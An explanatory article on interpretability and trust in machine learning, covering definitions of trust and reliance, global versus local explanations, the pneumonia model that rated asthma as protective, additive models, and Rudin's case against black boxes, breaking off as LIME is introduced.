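# Interpretability and trust in AI: debugging, robustness, bias removal, and global versus local explanations

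## What trust and interpretability mean, and why they are linked

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs. The term comes from machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a large set of examples, instead of engineers writing the rules by hand. A small model may contain a dozen such numbers, which a person can read like a scorecard, but a large neural network contains billions, and nobody can tell by reading them why it flagged an X-ray or turned down a loan. Engineers call such a model a black box.

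People often say that we can trust an AI system only if we can see how it works. Whether this is true depends on what "trust" and "see how it works" mean, and each phrase covers several different things. The idea has nevertheless influenced both research funding and law. In 2016 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, began a programme on "explainable AI". Its main aim was to win users' trust, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). The European Union adopted its data protection regulation the same year, and many readers interpreted it as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

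### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's confidence in a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely whether it deserves that confidence. People can trust a bad model or distrust a good one, so increasing trust is not in itself an improvement.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) sets out how trust and interpretability should connect. It defines trust in a model as believing that the model will keep to some "contract" and accepting that one stands to lose if it does not. The contract is whatever behaviour the person counts on, such as correct diagnoses, equal treatment of racial groups or the protection of private data. A loan officer may therefore trust a credit model to be accurate but not to be fair. Because this definition requires risk, asking volunteers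 whether they trust a model on a trivial task with nothing at stake does not measure trust.

On this account, trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a company with a large budget, which may build both a good model and a polished interface, so the two tend to go together. If a user trusts the model because of the interface, making the model worse would not change her trust, which is therefore unwarranted even if the model is good. Researchers can test for this by measuring trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Likewise, distrust is warranted when the model's untrustworthiness causes it, and an explanation that makes people distrust a bad model is successful.

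Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands how the model actually reaches its outputs and the process fits her idea of sound reasoning. Extrinsic trust is based on behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. It is ultimately trust in the test, so it is warranted only as far as the test cases resemble future cases. Anyone who says we can trust only systems whose reasoning we can see is denying that extrinsic trust is ever enough, a view few people would hold about doctors.

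Another example from Jacovi and colleagues, here with invented numbers, shows what an explanation might add. Suppose a model that answers yes or no is right for 90% of one half of the population and 10% of the other half. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin flip. An explanation that exposes this pattern does not change the model's accuracy, but a user who knows the pattern can accept the answers for the first half, reverse them for the second, and be right 90% of the time.

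Reliance describes whether a person follows a system's advice. Experimenters on decision-making use the word this way, but Jacovi and colleagues reserve it for confidence in objects, such as a stool that holds one's weight. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate. A person may rate a system highly merely because it agrees with her, or follow one she distrusts because she has no choice.

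Most of these experiments record the participant's answer before and after showing the system's advice. The first answer shows where the two disagreed, which matters because agreement doesn't reveal whether the participant relied on the advice. If both call a mole benign, for example, she may simply have kept her own answer. When they disagree, reliance can be measured by how often participants switch when they were wrong and the advice was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong.

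Even these rates judge by hindsight, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think that a mistake. Suppose that a system is right in nine out of ten cases that look alike, and the person in six. Following the advice every time is the best she can do, yet the usual definition books the tenth case as overreliance. Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance as a probability:

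γ = Pr(final answer = AI's advice | AI's advice ≠ own first answer)

They then compare a person's γ with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. A γ above the ideal indicates overreliance, and one below it indicates underreliance. The points the person loses relative to this ideal are divided into reliance loss, which comes from following the advice too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions, even if the overall rate is right.

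An ideal decision-maker sees the case and the advice and knows how often each source is right, so an explanation computed from the same case and advice cannot improve her choice. Explanations can help only because real people fall short of this ideal, and experiments are needed to show whether explanations do help them.

### What there is to see

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished two meanings of the word. One is transparency, which means understanding how the model works. Lipton considers it at three levels. The whole model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. Its parts are transparent if each input and each number has a plain meaning, like a branch in a decision tree that reads "blood pressure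 over 150". Its training is transparent if someone can prove, for instance, that the procedure settles on a single solution.

A model can be transparent at one level but not at another. A decision tree with thousands of branches has readable parts, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind, and Lipton suggests that a compact neural network may be more transparent. Readable parts can also be misleading. In a weighted sum that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age and infancy.

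Lipton's other idea is post-hoc explanation, which does not require understanding the model's mechanism. A separate method, applied after training, explains a model that is not itself readable. The explanation may be a sentence, a picture that highlights parts of an image, or a set of similar cases. People explain themselves in much the same way, since the process by which someone makes a decision may be quite different from the process by which she explains it. Admissions officers, for example, have cited "leadership" to justify racially discriminatory choices, and Lipton warns that engineers who tune explanations to please their audience may build software that misleads in the same way. Such explanations lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. A glass-box model is simple enough that its own workings serve as a faithful explanation,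 which is why some researchers want only these models used for high-stakes decisions.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system, and so cannot fully test for it. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. An engineer can compute the margin of error for a missile's uncertain position, but not for a goal that was never written down. A clinical model may be very good at choosing drugs that lower cholesterol but take no account of whether patients will keep taking them. A lender may want "fair" decisions but be unable to turn fairness into a formula. The designers of a self-driving car cannot list every situation in which it might fail.

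Lipton similarly argues that people ask for interpretation when the score a model maximises differs from what matters in use. This argument is more modest than the slogan about trust, since Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanation one of several ways to make such gaps visible. They also exempt systems whose errors have minor consequences and systems proven through long study and use, such as aircraft collision-avoidance software. If that exemption is right, high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation.

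### Global and local explanations

A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs, while a local explanation describes why it gave a particular output for one input. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect people to want global explanations when they look for bias or scientific insight, and local ones when they must justify a single decision, such as refusing a loan. Many local explanations are feature attributions, which score each part of the input for its effect on the output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known feature attribution methods.

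An invented case shows how each kind can go wrong while every number in it is correct. A bank's model starts all applicants at 50 points and looks at one feature, A, which an applicant either has or lacks. Half the applicants live in the north, where A raises the score by 10. The other half live in the south, where A lowers it by 10. The average effect of A over the whole population is

½ × (+10) + ½ × (−10) = 0

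A global explanation that reports average effects therefore shows A as irrelevant, even though A makes a 10-point difference for every applicant. For a northerner who has A, the local explanation "A added 10 points" is true, but anyone who generalises from it will be wrong about the entire south.

This problem is called aggregation bias. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) demonstrates it with a feature whose influence the researchers built in themselves. The standard global chart, which plots the average prediction as the feature varies, was almost flat, while the curves for individual cases rose and fell. This happens when features interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another, as the effect of A depends on region. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) warns that the global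 curve can hide a bias the model has learned, even when local explanations would reveal it. Its remedy is to split the population into regions within which the effect is roughly uniform, and to explain each region separately. In the bank's case, one split is enough to replace the misleading zero effect with an accurate explanation for each of the two groups.

Averaging the sizes of the effects and ignoring their signs would give 10, which shows that A matters but not whom it hurts. Collecting local explanations also helps, if the sample includes members of that group. When the two groups are equal in size, a few random cases are enough. But if the reversed effect applies to only 1% of applicants, an auditor who draws 100 applicants at random has a 37% chance of finding none of them.

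### Five arguments for looking inside

The belief that interpretability supports trust rests on at least five arguments, which differ in who examines the AI system and what they hope to gain.

| Purpose | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Removing bias | A model can score well and still treat a group unfairly. Someone who sees what drives its outputs can find the unfair part and change it. | Interpretability lets us remove bias. |
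| Debugging | A failed test shows that something is wrong and leaves the cause open. Engineers repair faults best when they know the cause. | Interpretability lets us debug. |
| Foreseeing failure | A model can pass its tests by means of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. Inspection can expose the shortcut before conditions change. | Interpretability lets us foresee failure under new conditions. |
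| Judging single outputs | An accurate model still errs, and its average accuracy gives no hint of when. A user who sees the reasons for an output can tell good ones from bad. | Explanations produce appropriate reliance. |
| Contesting decisions | To dispute a decision, a person must dispute its grounds. An explanation supplies the grounds. | People whom a model affects need explanations. |

The argument in each row depends mostly on its second premise. For bias, an inspector must correctly interpret what she finds. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor a man. Inside it, a researcher finds one unit that switches on whenever the translation comes out masculine. If every doctor in the training data was male and every male a doctor, the unit may stand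 for "doctor", in which case the system infers sex from profession, or it may stand for "male", which would be innocent. Only sentences from outside the training data can show which interpretation is right. Inspection can also raise false alarms. Afroogh and colleagues cite a criminal justice case where an explanation made a model appear to depend on race when it more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data.

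Debugging also requires that changing the supposed cause has the predicted effect and little else. Lee and colleagues report some successes, including a 2020 model that graded arthritis from knee X-rays by first predicting concepts that doctors had specified. The model improved markedly when experts corrected those intermediate predictions. They also report failures, including a 2024 study that used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a language model's internal activity into candidate concepts, to find a feature linked to refusing requests. The researchers found the feature in chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues favour interpretability but concede that many current findings fall short of what a repair would require.

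To foresee failure, inspectors must recognise a shortcut when they see one, ideally before a test reveals it. Their record is mixed. In one standard language task, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. In 2018, researchers discovered that models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences, a shortcut that could obviously fail elsewhere. A cleverly designed test exposed it, without anyone having to look inside a model. Lee and colleagues present finding shortcuts by inspection as a hope for the future.

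The argument about single outputs depends most on the user. The explanation has to be faithful, and the user has to know enough about the subject to recognise bad reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues observe that a layperson gains no intrinsic trust from even the simplest model if she doesn't know what sound reasoning in the field looks like. The user must also read the explanation. Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants took the mere presence of explanations as a sign of competence and did not weigh their content.

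Lipton set two conditions in 2016 for contesting a decision: the explanation must make claims that someone could show to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. The second condition depends on institutions, and no explanation method can supply it. A local explanation is also not always enough. If the invented bank tells a southerner that feature A lowered her score by 10 points, she can check whether she has A. But her best complaint is that A raises northerners' scores by 10 points, and she can't make it without a global explanation.

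### Is tested reliability enough?

The main objection to linking trust with interpretability is that a good track record is enough to justify trust. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019 using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium to steady mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. They were right to do so, because careful trials are often better evidence than theories about how a treatment works. If a black box makes more accurate diagnoses than a readable model, then insisting on the readable one harms patients. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position reliabilism and says it rests on an argument from consistency, that models should be judged by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

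Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes a dispute over when a clinician may use a black box's output. On the Validation View, she may use it if the system has passed the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she may use it only if she also has a post-hoc explanation of why the system produced that output. The two views therefore differ only on validated systems that come without an explanation.

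The usual reply is that tests cover only the conditions tested. Lee and colleagues stress that two models can behave identically on every test while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on a brittle shortcut. Their behaviour will differ only when conditions change. London responds that we can approve a model for stated uses, as regulators approve a drug for stated illnesses, and test it again when circumstances change. This is sensible, but it assumes that someone can tell which changes matter. A doctor can see that a patient is pregnant and that the trial excluded pregnant women, but she may not know that a model's accuracy depends on the make of the X-ray machine. Knowing how the model works would show which changes to worry about, so the usual reply succeeds to the extent that the available methods provide that knowledge. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026)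 proposes combining testing with inspection, using behavioural tests to identify a pattern and then studying the model's internals to establish how the model produces it.

Holm argues instead that validation can be insufficient even when conditions stay the same. If a validated system recommends removing both breasts of a patient with cancer, her doctor has a duty to discuss the options with her, and "the system is usually right" doesn't explain why this treatment promises more than the milder ones. Holm limits this claim to decisions that doctor and patient make together, and accepts that validation may be enough for others.

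In 2026 Afroogh and colleagues went further than London and attacked the whole field of explainable AI. They say the field makes five false assumptions: that explanations of a model's workings are always necessary or helpful for trust; that AI systems reason much as people do; that knowledge, human or artificial, forms largely by computation from data; that AI systems can reach reliable knowledge without continual checks by experts; and that explanations lead users to trust a system as much as it deserves. The claims about trust matter most, because experiments can settle them and the argument about single outputs depends on them. The claims about knowledge seem less damaging, because an engineer can use a feature attribution without holding any theory of how knowledge forms.

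They also argue that a post-hoc method, which explains a black box with a second, simpler model, is either superfluous or leads to an infinite regress. If the second model matches the first completely, the first was never a black box. If it does not, someone needs a third model to explain the mismatch, then a fourth, and so on. The regress argument looks weak, because people can use a map without a second map to explain its omissions, as long as they know roughly how large its errors are. Holm makes a similar point with the ideal gas law, which is false of every real gas but still explains how gases behave, and *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can improve the accuracy of clinicians who work with AI. In practice, the harder problem is that users of a post-hoc explanation often do not know how large its errors are.

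Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing explanations for users with expert verification and certification of what AI systems do. Their argument is narrower than their title suggests, because it excludes glass-box models and they grant that explanation tools help developers debug. One could accept their whole case against explanations for end users and still hold that looking inside AI systems makes them more trustworthy, because it lets developers find faults.

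## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective: debugging a whole model

In the mid-1990s a research project in Pittsburgh tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable, and admit the rest. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record listed 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and a history of asthma, and whether the patient died in hospital. About 11% did. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352.

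Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the project team decided against trying them on patients. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, explained the decision two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). One of the competing methods produced if-then rules that were less accurate than the networks, but anyone could read them. One rule gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death.

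Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule therefore described the records accurately, but it was dangerous to use for admission decisions because asthma patients who were sent home would lose the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

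The team assumed that the neural network had picked up the same pattern, though nobody could check by reading it. They could easily have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they worried about patterns they did not know about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received prompt treatment, for instance, a network that had learned from their outcomes might recommend sending them home. The team instead chose logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of features. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but the researchers could see and change that weight.

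This caution sacrificed some accuracy. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of pneumonia data, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on the 14,199 records the gap was about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues used a measure closer to the decision, the error rate, which is the share of patients who die among those a model picks as most likely to survive. Whether the models picked 10% of patients or 60%, their error rates were within 1% of each other.

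### Why test data could not reveal the fault

The rule learner did well on held-out data, the cases engineers usually keep back from training to check a model. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, tuned it so that a missed death counted thirty times as much as a needless admission. Its rules labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of those died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%. But all 1,521 had been in hospital, and the doctors needed to know how many would have died at home.

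A better test score would not have helped, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 8% of asthma patients die after intensive care and that 20% would die if sent home. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs the 20% figure. But the held-out records come from the same hospitals, which treated asthma patients in the same way, so the dangerous model, which predicts 8%, scores better than one that predicts 20%. More records from those hospitals would only make that result more certain.

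van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out a general version of the problem. They derived the conditions under which acting on a model's predictions harms a group of patients, and the model's accuracy on past data does not appear among them. Even a successful test on data from other hospitals is no guarantee. Monitoring the model once it is in use may not help either. In their example, a clinic gives radiotherapy only to cancer patients with slow-growing tumours, since a model predicts that they will live longest. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the clinic withholds treatment from exactly those who would benefit. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC rises.

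The asthma fault would probably have come to light in use, but only after patients the model had rated low-risk started to die. By the same analysis, a harmful model's AUC falls if everyone was previously treated and only the patients it rates low-risk lose treatment. Caruana (2017) illustrated the danger in a lecture with an imaginary model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95. He would not let a hospital use it until a human expert could understand and edit it.

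Ambrosino and colleagues had noticed the general danger by considering where the data came from, without looking inside any model. They warned that their database held only inpatients, so anyone who used it to choose patients for home treatment had to assume that low-risk patients would do no worse at home. They planned to check this assumption against records that included outpatients. The readable rule then showed for which patients the assumption failed.

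### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a generalized additive model (GAM). In logistic regression, each feature contributes its value times a fixed weight, so the score can only rise or fall steadily with, say, age. A GAM replaces the weight with a curve of any shape. Their version also has terms for some pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

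Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if she survives, so E[y] is her probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so that adding contributions never gives a probability below 0 or above 1. The baseline β₀ is the same for every patient. Each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of features, which software can display as a heat map.

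The explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released with *InterpretML*, is a GAM of this kind. Training starts with flat curves. The program takes one feature, such as age, and fits a small decision tree that splits patients by age alone to best reduce the model's current errors. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve, does the same for each of the other features in turn, and repeats the cycle many times. Because each step is tiny and every cycle includes all the features, their order does not matter, and the model tends to divide an effect among features that carry overlapping information.

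For the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues first fitted the curves for single features. They then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how well each explained the remaining errors, and kept ten. They trained the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and drew error bars to show how much the resulting curves differed. The finished model consists entirely of 56 charts, 46 for single features and ten for pairs.

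The age curve is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86, so youth lowers the predicted risk and old age raises it. The curve also jumps at 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed patients' insurance or their willingness to seek help, but they cannot rule out an accident of the data. The heart-rate curve is oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers found no patients recorded in that range, because whoever compiled the database had entered all normal and missing heart rates as zero.

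The same charts explain single predictions exactly, because a patient's log-odds equal the baseline plus the sum of her values on the charts. Explaining single predictions matters more as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with over 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study, but they could sort the terms by how much each added to one patient's risk. For a patient with a predicted 93% chance of returning within 30 days, the largest contributions came from the number of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year.

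### Deleting the asthma term

A hypothetical patient has an asthma term of −0.3, and her baseline and other terms add up to log-odds of −2.0. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts log-odds s to a probability.

| What the clinician does with the asthma term | Log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it as learned (−0.3) | −2.3 | 9.1% |
| Deletes it (0) | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Redraws it as harmful (+0.3) | −1.7 | 15.4% |

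If the hospital treats everyone with a risk below 10% at home, deleting the term means she is admitted instead. The invented −0.3 is close to the real effect. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted an additive model to the same records and found that asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, which corresponds to a term of about −0.22.

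Removing a chart does not push predictions up or down overall, because the training procedure shifts each chart so that its average over all patients is zero. Wang and colleagues (2021) built the interactive tool *GAM Changer* for this sort of editing. But deleting the asthma chart only makes the model ignore asthma. An asthma patient at home is at higher risk than a similar patient without asthma, and inpatient records cannot show how much higher. A clinician who redraws the chart at +0.3 is therefore relying on medical knowledge or a guess. Caruana and colleagues did not test whether an edited model would make better admission decisions, and could not have done so with their data.

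They did find more faults of the kind the 1990s team had feared. A history of chest pain or chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, probably because those patients also received early and aggressive care. The original project had missed both faults. Lengerich and colleagues estimated that the odds fell by more than 30% for chest pain and 18% for lung disease.

Someone could test the neural network for such problems without inspecting its internals by entering a patient's record twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the answers. Doing this for each of 46 features would take an afternoon. Pairs of features require far more comparisons, and combinations of three or more soon become unmanageable, so the tester never knows whether any problems remain. The real advantage of a glass-box model in debugging is that a reader who has checked all 56 charts of the additive model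 has checked everything it computes. The reader still has to know enough medicine to find a protective asthma term suspicious.

### Rudin's argument

Caruana and colleagues compared their model on both tasks with others, including random forests and boosted trees, which are both hard to interpret. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, and boosted trees add up many trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

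| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs came first on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmission. The comparison did not include neural networks, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the new model matched the best of the 1990s networks. Twenty years later, the project would not have had to choose between accuracy and readability, as it originally did.

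The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this is the normal situation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. She argues that when data come as a table of meaningful features, complex and simple methods often show no significant difference in performance. Interpretability can even improve accuracy, since people who understand a model can find and correct mistakes in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains.

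Rudin's other main premise, which Afroogh and colleagues share, is that no post-hoc explanation can match a black box completely. She concludes that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user cannot trust the explanation, and so cannot trust the model. How much this disagreement matters depends largely on the size of the explanation's errors, which can be considerable. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) checked post-hoc methods against a glass-box model, whose true workings they could read directly. The feature attribution method LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten most important features.

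Rudin also describes practical problems with complex models. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, over half the forms will contain an error. She compares COMPAS with three rules that a learning algorithm produced from Florida data. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Their error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, and a defendant can check the prediction in her head.

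Rudin derives a possible law from this, which would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the strong version to require deployers to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Such a proof is almost never possible, so the requirement comes close to a ban. The weaker version seems more workable, because anyone can train an additive model and publish the result.

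The pneumonia case supports Rudin's conclusion better than it supports the wording of her law. In the 1990s the network was more accurate than the readable models, so a law that bans black boxes only when a readable model performs equally well would have allowed it. But the team had reason to distrust the accuracy measurements. If a model can score well on held-out data by learning a dangerous pattern, held-out accuracy is a poor standard for deciding when a hospital may give up readability.

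### Does readability cost accuracy?

On tabular data, comparisons mostly support Rudin's view. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested models on ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. The explainable boosting machine and boosted trees that could combine features both averaged an AUC of 0.866, and random forests averaged 0.855. Reference works have often taken the opposite view. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes additive models as known to perform worse than complex ones, and *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, which presents a recent score for Ontario, still introduces explainable boosting machines as methods that sacrifice accuracy for explainability.

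Some results differ from the average, though. On records from one intensive care unit, random forests reached 0.860 and the best additive model 0.835, a larger gap than the one that had troubled the pneumonia team. Some tasks depend on combinations of features that an additive model leaves out.

Since then, tabular foundation models have emerged as competitors. These are large networks that can classify the rows of an unfamiliar table without further training. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared two of them and seven other methods with an explainable boosting machine at identifying which of 442,067 respondents to an American health survey had had a heart attack. After removing two misleading features, they measured an AUC of 0.8430 for the boosting machine and 0.8440 for the better foundation model. The boosting machine took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while the foundation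 model took about 19 minutes.

Additive models are poorly suited to images and language because they need each input to mean the same thing in every record, as age does. The brightness of the pixel in row 40, column 12 means nothing by itself, so a curve for it would be unreadable and useless. Much the same is true of the seventh word in a sentence. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can still build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy, for instance by having them reason from similar cases. Even so, a person can't check such a network from end to end by reading a short set of charts, as was possible in the pneumonia case. Nobody has built a glass-box model that comes near a large language model at writing or answering questions.

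Experts can get around this difficulty by first turning the image into a few meaningful measurements. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) does this with satellite images, using an explainable boosting machine to find overshooting tops, the domes that rise above a thundercloud where the updraught is strongest. Creating the measurements takes considerable effort and must be redone for every application. The approach may also lower average accuracy, which developers must weigh against a smaller risk of catastrophic errors. Rudin also concedes that interpretable models need more computing and expertise, but argues that when lives depend on a model, a flawed one is worse than the extra effort.

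### When equally accurate models disagree

Caruana and colleagues warned in 2015 against treating their model's curves as facts about the world, which is easy to do when charts are so readable. The curves reflect correlations, and adding or removing a feature would change the curves for the other features. Suppose that two features, A and B, always occur together and jointly add 0.4 to the log-odds. A model can assign 0.4 to A and nothing to B, 0.2 to each, or 1.0 to A and −0.6 to B. All three versions make identical predictions, but B looks protective in the last one. If a clinician deletes B because it looks wrong, the predicted risk will rise for everyone who has both features.

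Real features are rarely identical, but correlated features cause a weaker form of the same problem. Chang and colleagues used different algorithms to train several additive models on the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The models had almost the same AUC, about 0.74. One model's chart for race was nearly flat, which would suggest that race played no role, while another's showed a strong effect. The flat chart came from an algorithm that updates only the most useful feature at each step, so its model relies on few features. Chang and colleagues explain that such a model can capture a racial difference through features correlated with race, where the user won't notice it. The explainable boosting machine, which updates every feature in turn, showed a larger effect of race.

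Sparsity also reduced accuracy more for small groups. On census income data, switching from the boosting machine to the sparse algorithm increased the average prediction error by 5%, but by 19% for the 271 people the census listed under "other" races. This is a problem for Rudin's position, since she often treats a small number of features as a mark of interpretability. It does not contradict her claim that glass-box models are faithful, because each chart correctly describes its own model. But a chart can describe its model correctly without showing whether the data contain a racial bias, so an auditor who reads only one model may reach the wrong answer.

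Chang and colleagues recommend additive models built from trees, partly because these can follow sudden jumps. On intensive care data, such a model showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332 on a measure of lung function. That number was the average, filled in for patients who had not been tested, and those patients were mostly healthier. A smoother kind of additive model missed the drop. But trees can also produce false jumps. When the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve for blood pressure, the tree-based models still showed a jump at 225. Charran and Das Mahapatra (2023) report in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* that redundant features can also cause explainable boosting machines to learn false interactions between pairs of features. They propose selecting features more carefully before training.

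### Searching medical data for faults

Lengerich and colleagues wrote a program that inspects the curves automatically. It first fits an explainable boosting machine. For each jump in a curve, it tests whether the data are more probable with the jump or with a straight line in its place. It also looks for curves that rise and then fall. A curve that falls and then rises is normal, since most bodily measurements have a healthy middle range, but a risk that peaks and then declines as a patient gets sicker suggests that treatment is lowering it.

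The search covered three sets of intensive care records from one Boston hospital, spanning about three decades. In all three, the risk of death fell once sodium in the blood exceeded 150 units, although such levels are dangerous. In the newest set, with 76,540 hospital stays, the risk from creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, was highest between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and then dropped sharply. Treatment records supported the suspected cause. Doctors gave more fluids at the high sodium levels, and the use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. A hospital that used these predictions to allocate care could take it from the patients who benefit most. The curves also suggest that moderately ill patients might benefit from earlier treatment, but only a prospective study could confirm that.

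Hospitals that have kept treatment records can check the jumps against them to rule out any that the algorithm invented. But the search only works on features with an ordered scale. Asthma is recorded as yes or no, so its chart has no shape that a program could flag as strange. Finding the original fault would still take a person who knows that asthma is dangerous.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a different fault in the heart-attack survey. Published models based on this survey commonly report AUCs of about 0.89, but two of the features behind that figure, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, may well follow a heart attack. Without them, the AUCs of all ten models dropped to about 0.84. This fault is called target leakage because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. The researchers considered what each survey question meant and identified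 the two features before they trained any model. Reading the model was unnecessary because the fault was already visible in the list of inputs. Knowledge of the data also came first with the inpatient-only database in 1995.

They also tried editing a model to make it fairer. With a single cut-off for everyone, the boosting machine recognised about 75% of women's past heart attacks and 89% of men's. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five runs. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, because other features, such as height, still carry information about sex. Adjusting the baseline for each sex as well reduced it to 1.0. But simply using different cut-offs for women and men worked nearly as well, leaving a gap of 1.3 points for the boosting machine and 1.1 for an uninterpretable set of boosted trees.

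## A husky classified as a wolf: explaining single predictions

A reader can check the pneumonia model chart by chart, but a network that classifies photographs has no comparable charts. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed explaining such models one prediction at a time. Ribeiro and his colleagues tried their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), on a classifier they had deliberately made bad.

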